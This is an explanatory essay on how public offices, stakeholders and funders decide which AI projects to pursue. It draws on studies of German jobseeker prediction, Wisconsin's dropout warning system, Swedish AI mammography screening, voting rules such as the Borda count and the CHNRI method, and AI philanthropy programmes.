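Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo call prediction "a first and last-mile effort", meaning that small improvements in a model help most when it explains almost nothing or almost everything. With a very weak model, even a little information is much better than choosing people at random. When the model is nearly perfect, improvements help a lot again only if the office can screen exactly as many people as it wants to find, because each interview with the wrong person then replaces one with the right person. In between, screening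 more people usually finds more of the target group than improving the model does. Ignoring costs, this holds for small, equal improvements in the model and in screening capacity when R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the target group is between 3 and 50 per cent of the population, and the office can screen no more people than it wants to find.

The formula treats unnecessary interviews as harmless. When the office doubles its interviews, those with people outside the target group rise from 113 to 262. This hardly matters if the interview offers help, but it matters if people lose benefits for missing it. Perdomo likewise restricts the original results to programmes that mostly benefit the people they reach, that have known costs and that have effects the model describes correctly.

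### German jobseekers

The same study tested the theory on a 2 per cent sample of German labour records, which don't follow bell curves. It trained a model on spells of unemployment that began in 2010 and 2011, then tested it on spells from 2015, because a real employment office would have only past data to learn from. The model used 80 variables, including age, work history and last job, but its R² was only 0.15, which is typical of attempts to predict how people's lives will go.

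About 15 per cent of the spells lasted more than a year. An office that screened the 10 per cent of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells would have found 28 per cent of these cases. Screening 25 per cent would have found 56 per cent, and finding three-quarters would have required screening about 40 per cent of all jobseekers. At the model's actual accuracy, screening a further 10 per cent of all jobseekers generally found more people than raising R² by 0.1.

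A much simpler model, a decision tree with four levels of questions that fits on a sheet of paper, was only 1 to 8 per cent worse at finding the long-term unemployed. In *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) later sorted the variables in a newer set of German records into five groups and found that most of the benefit came from one group, the jobseeker's past dealings with the employment agency. An office might therefore get most of what a risk score offers from a rule based on that history alone, without an AI project.

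The studies measured how well people could be found, but did not test whether support would have shortened anyone's unemployment. The ratio calculation simulated better models by shrinking every error by the same proportion, whereas real improvements may help with some jobseekers more than others. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues acknowledge that interviews or questionnaires could add information that the agency's records lack.

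### A school warning system

Wisconsin's education department launched the Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. The system used more than 40 facts about each pupil and school to estimate the pupil's chance of finishing high school on time, then labelled the pupil low, moderate or high risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated what happened after the system went into use, based on records of about 215,000 pupils.

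The system sorted pupils well. Nearly 97 per cent of those with a low-risk label graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70 per cent of those with a high-risk label. A high-risk label ought to make its own prediction less accurate, because a pupil who gets help should become more likely to graduate. In medicine, the reverse can happen if doctors withhold treatment from patients whom a model predicts will do badly. Those patients may then do badly because they weren't treated, which would make the model look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* therefore recommends judging such models by changes in treatment and in patients' health, and less by their accuracy.

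Perdomo and colleagues estimated the effect of the Wisconsin labels by comparing pupils whose scores fell just on either side of the high-risk threshold. These pupils were almost alike apart from the label and any help it brought. The high-risk label appeared to raise the chance of graduating on time by about 5 percentage points, which would be a large gain. But the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −2 to 12 points, so the label may have had no effect.

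Perdomo and colleagues then built two new models, one using all the available data on pupils and their schools, and the other using only data on schools and districts. They used each model to pick out the 11 per cent of pupils with the highest predicted risk. Of the pupils picked by the full model, 61 per cent graduated on time, compared with 68 per cent of those picked by the school-level model. They concluded that choosing schools would work as well as choosing pupils. It would also be cheaper, and it would allow remedies such as smaller classes, which can't be given to a single pupil.

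The claim that the school-level model works "just as well" assumes that help adds the same amount to each pupil's chances unless the pupil is already almost certain to graduate. The full model is better at finding pupils who will not graduate on time. Of every 100 pupils it selects, 39 do not, compared with 32 for the school-level model. The school-level model also misses struggling pupils in good schools.

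The evidence better supports the conclusion that schools lacked effective interventions, not predictions. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools accounted for a tenth of its dropouts, so officials hardly needed a risk score to know where to start. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reports that the department gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and did not systematically record what schools did. In the notation of the umbrella equation, Wisconsin had a good estimate of Y (whether a student would drop out) but almost no information about ∂Y/∂D (how intervening would change that outcome).

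Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying their Wisconsin findings to somewhere like New York City. Wisconsin's school districts are very unequal, and *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) summarises a theoretical result that choosing individuals beats choosing whole groups, such as schools, only when inequality between the groups is low and the budget is high. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues cite a study of eviction prevention in which choosing individuals worked much better than choosing neighbourhoods.

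### Breast cancer screening

A Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening had a much clearer result. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, and radiologists are in short supply. The trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to screening with AI or to the usual two readers. In the AI group, each scan got a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and the AI marked suspicious areas for them. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in January, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

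| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The first difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The last one could be, because the confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer cancers between screenings to 18 per cent more. The trial was designed to show that AI was no more than 20 per cent worse on this measure, and it did. Radiologists also had 44 per cent less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

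Wisconsin's schools had to work out for themselves how to respond to a high-risk label, but the Swedish clinics already had a routine. Their radiologists were looking for one well-defined thing, cancer. The clinics recalled people with suspicious scans for further tests, and treatment existed for the cancers they found. The trial also compared AI with what the clinics would otherwise have done, as Jessica recommends.

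AI both improved detection and saved radiologists time, whereas the prediction-access ratio treats better prediction and greater capacity as competing uses of money. An office should therefore ask both whether an AI system predicts well and whether it would free staff to see more people.

However, the trial does not fully test whether AI suits the problem. Its results concern detection and do not show whether fewer women died. Kristina Lång, who led the study, said that researchers still needed to examine cost-effectiveness and later rounds of screening (Medical Dialogues, *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening*). The trial also did not compare AI with other ways of spending the money, such as reaching women who do not come to screening.

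### Language models and agents

Three of the employment office's four candidates do not need a model that ranks people. A summary of a case file has no R², and help with forms has no "share of the worst-off found". The formulas for the prediction-access ratio therefore don't apply, nor does the result about the first and last mile. The broader comparison with other uses of the money does, and so do four practical checks. For the invented office, the answers might look like this:

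| Candidate | Can someone verify the output? | What does an error cost? | Who acts on it? | What simpler remedy might do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | Only months later | Someone misses out on counselling | Caseworkers, if they have places to offer | A rule based on past unemployment |
| Help with forms | Partly, but applicants may not notice a wrong answer | A refused or delayed claim | The applicant | A shorter form or an interpreter |
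| Late payments | Yes, against the claims system | A few minutes for a false alarm, more for a wrong payment | Staff, or an AI agent with access to the system | A daily list of claims that nobody has touched for two weeks |
| Case summaries | Yes, but it takes time | A caseworker overlooks an illness or a deadline | The caseworker | A standard first page that staff keep up to date |

Verification matters most for language models because their wrong answers can look just like right ones. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026), written for policymakers, recommends treating a model's output as unverified until someone has checked it against the original sources. The tool's value then depends on how much quicker it is to check the output than to do the work without the tool.

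Suppose a caseworker needs 30 minutes to read a file, or ten minutes to check an AI summary against it. Even after checking, one summary in 50 contains an error that takes five hours to correct, an average of six minutes per summary. The tool then saves 14 minutes per file. If proper checking takes 25 minutes, it wastes a minute per file. The office may never count the five hours if the jobseeker is the one who spends them correcting the error.

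Published test scores can only partly replace trying a model on an organisation's own files. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), which compared language models for use by the Dutch government, found that no model was best at everything. It also warns that a model with good scores for general factual accuracy may perform differently on an organisation's own subject. *From Performance to Purpose* (2026) argues more broadly that a model's usefulness depends on technical, social and policy factors, including how it fits into people's work.

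Who acts on the output matters more with AI agents. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) found that language models could help social workers by bringing up a case's history and other relevant information. But social workers make uncertain decisions that they have to be able to defend. If an agent changes a case itself, no caseworker will catch a mistake unless the office requires approval first. An agent could reasonably alert staff to stalled claims without approval, because a false alarm is easy to ignore. Wrongly closing a claim is more serious, because the claimant may miss a rent payment before anyone notices.

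Simpler remedies are easy to overlook when the money is for AI. The late-payments project might need only a database query, or another person on the team where claims get stuck. The CRAFT principles include the choice of whether to use a language model at all, and recommend that policymakers stay able to do the work without one.

### What the people affected have to supply

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues say their method requires well-specified goals, the cost of prediction, and the costs and effects of the alternatives. Financial accounts can provide many of the costs, and trials can estimate the effects. People have to choose the goal, and their choice can completely change the method's answer.

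Their study of cash payments in Ethiopia shows how. It used survey data on 4,694 households to simulate a programme that could spend money on payments of $100 or on surveys, at $13 each, to find out which households were poor. When the goal was to reach as many households below the poverty line as possible, the best plan was to expand payments and surveys together as the budget grew. When a payment counted for more the poorer the household was, the best plan was to spend much of the initial budget on surveys. By the formula the study used for this second goal, $100 is worth about seven times as much to a household living on $500 a year as to one living on $1,000.

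Both goals are reasonable, and no dataset can show which is right. A developer who runs the test and picks the goal for convenience may decide the result without noticing. The jobseekers' office faces the same kind of choice, because it has to decide whether finding someone who will be unemployed for two years matters more than finding someone who will be unemployed for 13 months.

Stakeholders also know about harms that nobody has recorded. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), two Black students from Wisconsin argued that the words "high risk" single out students of colour and do not motivate struggling students to graduate. The department's data did not record this. Caseworkers would know whether any counselling places are available for the people a score identifies, and applicants would know which question on a form made them give up.

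Their knowledge has limits too. The students could say that the label was discouraging, but not whether it lowered graduation rates overall. Perdomo and colleagues' best estimate is that it raised them, at least for students near the threshold, though the estimate is too uncertain to rule out harm. Jobseekers can say that they value counselling, but the office would need a trial to learn whether counselling gets them into work sooner.

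## Who is asked, and how their rankings are combined

Suppose all four of the employment office's candidates pass their suitability tests, and the office lets its stakeholders choose among them. Jobseekers and caseworkers want different things, so the office has to decide whose rankings to count and how to combine them. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn conflicting preferences into one decision, shows that these decisions can change the winner even when everyone's rankings stay the same.

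### Fifteen ballots

In this example, 15 people come to a meeting at the office. Members of the same group rank the candidates in the same order, to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 jobseekers | Late payments | Forms | Case summaries | Risk score |
| 5 caseworkers | Case summaries | Forms | Late payments | Risk score |
| 4 developers | Risk score | Case summaries | Forms | Late payments |

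The office gives a candidate 3 points for each first place, 2 for a second, 1 for a third and none for a fourth. This is the Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda promoted in the eighteenth century. Case summaries, for example, get 6 × 1 + 5 × 3 + 4 × 2 = 29 points.

| Who votes | Late payments | Forms | Case summaries | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 people | 23 | 26 | **29** | 12 |
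| Jobseekers and caseworkers only | **23** | 22 | 21 | 0 |

The developers' ballots change the winner from late payments to case summaries, although their own favourite comes last either way. Two developers would have been enough to change the winner; with only one, late payments, forms and case summaries would have tied on 23.

The counting rule also affects which project wins. If all 15 people voted only for their favourite, late payments would win with six votes, against five for case summaries and four for the risk score. Yet nine of the 15 prefer case summaries to late payments, and case summaries would also beat each of the other two candidates in a head-to-head vote. Supporters of either project could therefore defend a rule that makes it win.

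According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), the Borda count favours options that most people find acceptable over options that some people love and others strongly oppose. An office might well want that, but the points do not show how much the result matters to anyone. A jobseeker's ballot puts late payments two points ahead of case summaries whether a delay is a nuisance or means they can't pay the rent.

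### The CHNRI method

People can judge each project against several criteria instead of ranking whole projects. The Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI), with money from the World Bank, developed a method for this in health research. In *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)*, Rudan (2025), who led the method's development, counts more than 200 published exercises that have used it.

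The organisers first define the health problem, the population and the time available, and choose the criteria for judging research ideas. The five standard criteria are whether researchers could answer the question, whether the answer would lead to an effective treatment or service, whether health systems could afford and deliver it, how much disease it could prevent, and whether it would make health more equal. Dozens of experts then propose research ideas, and the organisers merge similar ones.

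Finally, the experts say whether each idea is likely to meet each criterion. In *Setting Research Priorities to Reduce Almost One Million Deaths from Birth Asphyxia*, which used the method, a yes counted as 1, a no as 0 and an informed but undecided answer as 0.5. Experts who did not know enough left the answer blank. The calculation has three parts:

criterion score = 100 × sum of answers ÷ number of answers received

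weight of a criterion = middle rank ÷ average rank that the wider group gives it

priority score = sum of (weight × criterion score) ÷ sum of weights

The middle rank is 3 when there are five criteria and 2 when there are three. If nobody sets weights, the priority score is a plain average.

The employment office could ask 11 experts whether it could build a late-payments system within a year. If five say yes, four say no, one is undecided and one leaves the answer blank, the score is 100 × 5.5 ÷ 10 = 55. The table compares this system with case summaries on three criteria. A wider group of jobseekers and caseworkers has ranked the criteria by importance.

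| Criterion | Late payments | Case summaries | Average rank | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible within a year | 55 | 90 | 2.5 | 0.80 |
| Large overall benefit | 65 | 70 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| Helps the worst-off | 70 | 40 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| **Priority score without weights** | 63.3 | **66.7** | | |
| **Priority score with weights** | **64.6** | 62.3 | | |

The weights reverse the result here because the two projects have similar averages and opposite strengths. Weights have seldom mattered this much in real exercises. *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method* (Yoshida, Wazny and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the first 50 exercises and found that weights had moved some ideas a few places but changed the overall order little. In a South African exercise on child health, the wider group gave equality 30 per cent more weight than equal weighting would have, but the same 20 ideas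 stayed at the top.

Only 12 of the 50 exercises drew on the views of a wider group. Five of those reused weights from a single survey of researchers, policymakers and health practitioners. The other seven used their own groups, mostly of 20 to 70 people, which often included researchers and officials.

The method also lets the wider group set a minimum score on a criterion, for example to reject any idea that does too little for equality. This could have given people outside the expert group more power than weights do. But Yoshida and colleagues write that organisers did not explain the minimums properly, and that groups typically set them at 25 to 30 per cent, which almost every idea passed.

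The expert scores are more dependable in that the rankings, Rudan reports, become very stable once 45 to 55 experts have scored the ideas. But this means only that adding more experts of the same kind would be unlikely to change the order. *Research priorities for data science and artificial intelligence in global health*, which used the CHNRI method, shows how much the kind of expert can matter. Experts from poorer countries put infectious diseases and fairer access to diagnosis first, while those from richer countries emphasised infrastructure and the analysis of climate data.

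In the usual CHNRI exercise, experts supply the ideas, and the wider group can only influence their order by saying which criteria matter most, such as helping the worst-off. If no expert had proposed an interpreter, jobseekers who wanted one could not add it to the list, however much weight they gave to that criterion. A James Lind Alliance partnership works in almost the opposite way, with patients, carers and clinicians proposing the questions and ranking them at a final workshop.

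The method can also give affected people a direct role. In Malawi, Nigeria and Zimbabwe, 40 to 70 people per country took part in exercises on preventing mothers from passing HIV to their children. They included people living with HIV, frontline health workers, researchers and officials, and everyone could propose and score ideas. The organisers therefore saw no need for a separate group to set weights. Yoshida and colleagues judge the resulting ideas highly relevant to each country, though nobody compared them with a list made by experts alone.

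### What the organisers have to settle first

Before a vote, the organisers have to decide whether each person or each group gets equal weight. In the vote without developers, late payments won only because there were six jobseekers and five caseworkers. If the two groups had equal weight, late payments, forms and case summaries would tie. The office could also weight the groups by their real size, but then a thousand jobseekers would outvote 40 caseworkers, even on a tool that only caseworkers would use.

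*Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024) warns that any such weights are subjective. It helps to agree on them before anyone knows the result, so that nobody can adjust them later to get a different winner, though people can still disagree about whether they are fair. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a way of sharing out a public budget in which participants set the weights before an algorithm combines their individual votes with the results of group discussion. Each participant then gets a "voting receipt" listing what their share of the virtual budget paid for.

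The list of options can be fixed or open. A fixed list is easier to explain and to cost, but whoever writes it has already made much of the choice. *Particip-AI* (2024) instead asks members of the public to suggest uses of AI, and to consider the harms and benefits of not developing them.

Near-duplicates on an open list can change the result, and the Borda count is particularly sensitive to them. Suppose a caseworker adds "summaries of medical documents" to the list, and all the jobseekers and caseworkers rank it just below case summaries. With five options, a first place is worth 4 points. Case summaries get 32 points, late payments 29 and forms 28, so the extra option has changed the winner without coming close to winning. The organisers can merge similar proposals before the vote, but that gives them some control over the result.

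Rankings can be secret or public. People who rank in public can explain their reasons and learn from one another, but a jobseeker may not want to contradict the office that pays their benefits. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that some workers in their survey may have hidden their real views because they worried about their jobs or surveillance. Rudan (2016), in an earlier article on the CHNRI method, argues that people with strong opinions can sway everyone else in group discussions, which is why CHNRI experts score separately by email.

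Public ballots also make tactical voting easier. If all 15 people vote and the jobseekers go last, they can see that case summaries are about to win. By moving case summaries from third place to last, below the risk score, they would cut its total to 23, and forms would win with 26. The jobseekers would get their second choice instead of their third by misstating what they want. An office could reduce both problems by holding an open discussion and then a secret ballot. (Researchers have compared meetings with ballots in village experiments.)

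Someone also has to pay for people's time. In *Setting Research Priorities to Reduce Global Mortality from Childhood Pneumonia by 2015*, 45 experts volunteered to score 158 research questions on five criteria, which is 790 scores for anyone who completed the list. The exercise had no specific funding. A professor may be able to do this during working hours, but a jobseeker might need money for childcare and a bus fare. If the office pays jobseekers, it should check that the payment will not reduce their benefits.

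Even a paid meeting will miss people, such as those who gave up halfway through an application, and they may want something different. If two of them joined the jobseekers and caseworkers and ranked forms first, late payments second and case summaries third, forms would win by 28 points to 27. The office could look for them through advice centres, or telephone people who had started a form and left a number. Yoshida and colleagues suggest deciding which kinds of people a group needs and then finding someone of each kind.

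Software can also vote for people who can't attend every decision. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues tried this in *WeBuildAI* (2019) with an American non-profit that passes donated food to other organisations. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) describes the models for 18 individual stakeholders from four groups: donors, volunteers, staff and the organisations that receive the food. Each model estimated how its stakeholder would value possible recipients, using facts such as travel time, local poverty and the date of the last donation. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) explains that the system then combined the models' rankings with the Borda count.

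This approach suits decisions that recur in much the same form, such as where to send the next delivery. An office that chooses one AI project a year would have little data to train such models. The models also represent only the people who helped build them, and the four groups did not include the people who ate the food.

### Proposals from social choice theory

In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) want stakeholders to have a say at every stage of AI development, beginning with whether to build a system at all. They suggest that people could set conditions for approval as well as voting yes or no. For example, five people at an office might say they would accept errors in at most 1, 2, 2, 3 or 50 of every 1,000 automated payments. Averaging their answers would set the limit at 11.6, which four of the five would reject. The median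 is 2, and the person who said 50 could not raise it by saying 500.

People would also have to choose what to measure, such as payment errors or unequal treatment. Bachmann and colleagues compare this to electing a committee, for which theorists already have rules for representing different groups fairly. They know of no earlier work on choosing the measures and the limits together.

In their model, the company that controls or develops a system is not a stakeholder, because it already decides what the system will do. At the employment office, this rule would exclude the four developers, and late payments would win. The rule seems reasonable because the developers will have plenty of influence later, but it determines the result before anyone has voted.

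Voting theorists usually want a voting rule to treat all voters alike. Bachmann and colleagues doubt that this is always right for AI, because a system may affect some people much more than others. They propose that a democratic body, such as a council advised by experts, should decide how much weight each group gets. But someone then has to choose the council and decide how its members vote, which raises the same problem again. Still, a council might find it easier to agree on fair weights before it knows which projects they would favour.

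They also recommend judging fairness over a series of decisions. If the office chose a project every year and six jobseekers always outvoted five caseworkers, the caseworkers might never get a project they wanted. A proportional rule would let the caseworkers decide nearly half of the projects over time.

Developers already use something like the Borda count when they train language models. People compare pairs of answers, and a scoring system learns from their choices which kinds of answer to reward. Halpern and colleagues show that this method ranks answers in the same order as a Borda count if the data are complete and there are no limits on the scores. With the simplified scoring systems that developers need in practice, the method can rank an answer above one that everyone preferred.

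With only one comparison per person, it is also impossible to tell a group that hardly cares from one that is evenly split between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person could be enough under certain assumptions. For the office, this suggests asking jobseekers how badly a late payment affects them, as well as where they rank it.

The biggest gap in this work is practical. An office can use the theory to predict what a voting rule will do with a set of ballots, but it still has to decide who should fill them in. Bachmann and colleagues say that they have not specified who the stakeholders are, how to judge each group's importance, or how people without technical knowledge can express useful preferences. They also report no trial of their proposals.

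### Do people know enough to rank uses of AI?

The designers of the CHNRI method did not expect the public to propose or score ideas because, according to Yoshida and colleagues, they thought most people lacked the knowledge to tell the ideas apart. The same objection applies to AI. A jobseeker who has never seen an automatic case summary cannot know how often it leaves out something important, and may rank it too high or too low.

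Mun, Au Yeong and Schaich Borg (2025), in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, asked people whether ten possible uses of AI were acceptable, including an AI lawyer and digital medical advice. Their answers seemed to depend partly on how much they knew about AI, and also on their gender, education and employment. A panel that admitted only people who understood AI might therefore differ from the public in other ways too.

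A good reply to the objection is that one group can judge need and another can judge feasibility. Shao and colleagues asked workers which tasks they wanted to hand over to AI, and asked AI experts which tasks AI could do. They included the experts because workers may know their jobs very well but have little experience of what AI can do.

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) offers some support for separating questions about what AI is likely to do from questions about the value of it. It compares the views of 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the public on what AI might do within ten years. Their average ratings of how likely AI was to be able to optimise itself were fairly close, at 58 and 45 per cent, but the experts rated the value of this at plus 29 per cent and the public at minus 9.5. Both groups rated the value of AI controlling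 which messages people receive at about minus 40 per cent. Some of the disagreement about value may still arise because experts know of benefits that other people have not heard of.

The office can make the separation easier by asking people to rank problems instead of tools. A jobseeker doesn't need to understand databases to say that late payments are worse than confusing forms. Developers can then say which of these problems AI could help with, and at what cost.

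This gives developers less influence than a vote on the ranking, provided that they judge feasibility honestly. If they say that all four projects are feasible, late payments win. If they rule out late payments, three options remain in the jobseekers' and caseworkers' rankings, worth 2, 1 and 0 points, and forms beat case summaries by 17 to 16. Bachmann and colleagues warn that developers can easily use technical requirements to justify disregarding public opinion. The office should therefore ask for the developers' reasons in writing and have them checked by someone who will not be paid to build any of the four projects.

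## How funders decide which problems are worked on

The employment office can let jobseekers and caseworkers choose a project because it has its own money. Most charities have to ask a funder. Before publishing a funding call, the funder usually decides who may apply, whether the project has to use AI, how long the money will last, what counts as success and who will judge the proposals. Any of these decisions can exclude a problem before anyone has compared it with others.

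Suppose an advice charity in the same town helps jobseekers whose benefits arrive late. A foundation invites proposals for six-month AI projects. The charity thinks a daily list of stalled claims would help most, but the list wouldn't qualify because it doesn't use AI. An AI agent that finds the cause of each delay would qualify, but the office would need more than six months to agree to share its data. The charity has records of its own clients, so it proposes a model to predict which clients will miss an appointment. The foundation therefore receives no proposal about late payments and never has to decide whether to fund work on them.

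### What funders ask for

In *Funding AI for Good*, Lin, Kawakami and colleagues (2026) looked for decisions like these in 35 public documents from 2017 to 2025: 19 funding calls and 16 grant announcements. The documents cover about $410 million from 23 funders, including government agencies, foundations, non-profits and technology companies. Every funder had its headquarters in the global North, most often in the United States, although many of the programmes were for Africa or open to the whole world.

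Eligibility rules alone could strongly influence which problems were worked on. UNICEF's Innovation Fund sought for-profit start-ups with a working prototype, which had therefore already chosen their problem, and its call did not mention involving the people affected. By contrast, a funding call on language models in poorer countries required researchers from those countries to lead the projects and gave priority to proposals that would spend at least 80 per cent of the money there.

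Several funders treated AI as the solution without describing a specific problem. UNICEF suggested that applicants might use satellite images to map schools, but did not explain who needed the map. The Mozilla Foundation instead asked whether AI could help to record environmental damage, and pointed out that AI has a large carbon footprint.

Funders rarely said how they would measure the success of a finished system or who would define success, but their criteria for judging proposals give some idea. Google suggested measures of speed, accuracy, cost or scalability. Amazon wanted publications, presentations, and releases of code and data. The Lacuna Fund, which pays for datasets, also asked applicants to make sure that local people would go on using and maintaining the data.

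When funders expected applicants to involve a community at all, they rarely asked for more than consultation, and some asked for it only once the project was ready to implement. Google, for example, asked applicants to identify the partners and experts they needed for implementation. People who join at that stage can improve how a system works in their town, but it is too late for them to ask for a different system.

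Some funders gave others a say in these decisions. An Irish government prize required each team to have a "societal impact champion" to help identify the problem and advise on the solution. After its first mental health data prize attracted fewer South African applications than it had expected, the Wellcome Trust, a British health charity, gave an African research centre a leading role in choosing themes and selecting applicants for the next round. Teams had to include people with experience of mental health problems, and one such person would sit on the selection panel.

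The programmes lasted between three months and five years, with a median of a year and a half. Few offered money to keep a system running after deployment. Technical training was common, sometimes on the funder's own products, but none of the documents mentioned training in how to work with communities.

These findings describe what funders wrote. Lin and colleagues did not check what happened after the money was awarded. An applicant might involve people much earlier than a funder asks, or write a convincing paragraph about the community and then ignore that community. The researchers found the documents through English-language searches and say that the sample is not representative. They report most patterns as appearing in "several" or "a few" documents, so readers cannot work out what share of the $410 million came with late consultation. Nearly half of the documents were announcements,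 which are shorter than calls and may leave out requirements that applicants had to meet.

### What community organisations experienced

The interviews that Lin and colleagues published in 2024 give some idea of how funders' decisions affect a project. A technology company passed over the idea that one interviewee's organisation preferred and chose a language model for analysing policy documents instead. The students who built the model produced a publication. The company may have had a good reason for its choice, since the organisation could propose only ideas that seemed feasible in three months. Lin and colleagues did not interview the company or any other funder or developer, so the study doesn't include their side.

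Another interviewee, who was building a platform for sharing humanitarian data, said that someone at a foundation might love the idea and the team would then build it "with all the things the funder wants to see in it". The danger was that nobody in the field would want it in that form.

Short grants also left some projects without a working model. One organisation collected about a thousand measurements of grass to train a model that would judge the quality of grassland from satellite data. The technical support stopped when the funding ended after a year, and the organisation never got a working system. A project to track bees in Indian cities also had a year of funding, which was too little time to develop a workable model.

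Funders could influence who led a project and who its partners were. An organisation working on Indigenous languages considered putting its university partner in charge of an application because universities usually won the money. In a later round, the funder required it to partner with an organisation that did not understand the local context, and the collaboration failed.

The two projects that were deployed were a chatbot that answered farmers' questions and a platform that helped government agencies detect misinformation during elections. In both cases, a community organisation started the project to meet a specific need and helped choose the solution. The chatbot organisation insisted on training for its staff so that they could run it after the university left. The other organisation hired a software company, and its platform used linear regression, a basic statistical method that users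 could manage without highly trained analysts.

Lin and colleagues argue from cases like these that community organisations should help to lead projects from the beginning. The argument is plausible, but two successes are very little evidence. Both were among the seven projects, out of 14, that interviewees had started, which would happen about 23 per cent of the time even if it made no difference who started a project. The other five projects started by interviewees did not reach deployment, including the grassland project, whose organisation had also hired an outside company or contractor.

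### Three ways to design a call

Google's AI Impact Challenge of 2018 shows how much a funder can decide even when it accepts proposals on almost any social problem. According to its 2019 report, *Accelerating social good with artificial intelligence*, Google received 2,602 submissions from 119 countries and funded 20 of them, or about one in 130. The 20 organisations shared $25 million and also received coaching and credit for Google's cloud services.

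More than 200 technical and subject experts from inside and outside Google judged the submissions on five criteria: potential impact, appropriate use of AI, feasibility, scalability and responsibility. To show that their use of AI was appropriate, applicants had to demonstrate that it made possible a solution that would not otherwise exist. Google concluded that "machine learning is not always the right answer". Several organisations, for instance, wanted to use deep learning to match people with legal information, when a simple set of rules would have been faster and cheaper.

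The reviewers could reject a proposal like that, but they could not fund the set of rules instead. A good suitability test therefore kept Google from funding the wrong tool, but the people who needed legal information got nothing from the challenge.

The feasibility criterion, which required access to a meaningful dataset, may have favoured some problems over others. Google found that applicants working on crisis response, economic empowerment or equality were more likely to lack such a dataset. Vulnerable people may move often, worry more about privacy and take less part in the formal economy, so it is hard to collect data about them, whereas hospitals and schools produce records routinely. Health accounted for 27 per cent of submissions, economic empowerment for 11 per cent, and equality and inclusion for 9 per cent. Google did not report whether a lack of data caused this difference, but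 it recommended that funders pay for data collection.

Some winners still worked on problems of this kind. Skilllab, a Dutch organisation, received a grant to help refugees work out which European jobs fitted their skills. The migrants at the Berlin workshop wanted similar help from their employment office.

Two newer funders do not require grantees to use AI. One is the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit parent of the company that makes ChatGPT. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) reports that its People-First AI Fund gave 163 organisations a total of $50 million in October 2026. The grants are unrestricted, and recipients can choose any company's tools or none. The other is Humanity AI, an initiative of ten American foundations, which opened a $10 million call in September 2026 for work in which communities set the agenda.

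| | Google AI Impact Challenge | People-First AI Fund | Humanity AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2018 | 2026 | 2026 |
| Size of grants | $1.25 million on average | About $307,000 on average | $75,000 to $1 million |
| Who could apply | Non-profits, social enterprises and research institutions worldwide | US non-profits with budgets of $500,000 to $10 million | US non-profits, or individuals sponsored by one |
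| Subjects | Any major social or environmental problem | Support services, arts and culture, local journalism | Education, work and the economy, arts and humanities |
| Did the work have to use AI? | Yes | No | No |

The People-First AI Fund favours small organisations through its eligibility rules. Vota (2026), in *A Tsunami of AI Philanthropy Money Is Coming*, reports that the fund turns away think tanks and university-affiliated institutes, and limits each grant to 10 per cent of the recipient's annual budget. Nearly 3,000 organisations applied in the first round, in 2025, and 208 received money in the main set of grants. That success rate, about one in 14, was much higher than in Google's challenge.

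The same rules exclude the smallest groups. A dozen jobseekers who meet in a library do not have a budget of $500,000, although they may know more about late payments than a charity with 40 staff. Vota's main objection is that only American organisations can apply, although a health organisation in Kisumu, Kenya, could use $300,000 just as well as one in Cleveland.

Humanity AI comes closest to letting the people affected choose the problems. Its *Open Call for Proposals* counts a project as community-led if the people most affected by the technology define its goals, shape the approach and drive the work. They can propose rules for how AI is used, build their own AI, or oppose a system that does not serve them. Grants can last up to three years, and Humanity AI intends to pay them upfront where it can. According to the Humanity AI (2026) announcement, Beth Goldberg, who runs the initiative,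 wanted to see what a better future looks like "with AI or without it".

But the funders still chose the three subject areas, and a project has to be about AI even if it doesn't use any. The advice charity's clients could apply for money to challenge the employment office's risk score, but they would struggle to get any for a daily list of stalled claims, because the list has nothing to do with how people build, govern or use AI. An unrestricted grant from the People-First AI Fund could pay for the list if the charity first persuaded the fund that it wanted to explore AI. Of the three designs, the one from an AI company's own foundation therefore gives successful applicants the most freedom to spend the money as they choose.

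Funders can also fix the purpose but allow much more time. The Gates Foundation, Ballmer Group and other funders plan to spend $1 billion over 15 years on AI tools for public defenders, parole officers, social workers and others who help people in difficulty, the Chronicle of Philanthropy reports. Fifteen years is ten times the median length of the programmes in the 2026 analysis, and long enough to drop a tool that caseworkers dislike and try another.

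### What non-profits want to do with the money

Recipients of the People-First AI Fund mostly describe modest projects. According to the OpenAI Foundation, many want AI to help with administration so that their staff can spend more time with people. Those that provide support services also want to use it to translate information, explain complicated benefits rules and simplify applications.

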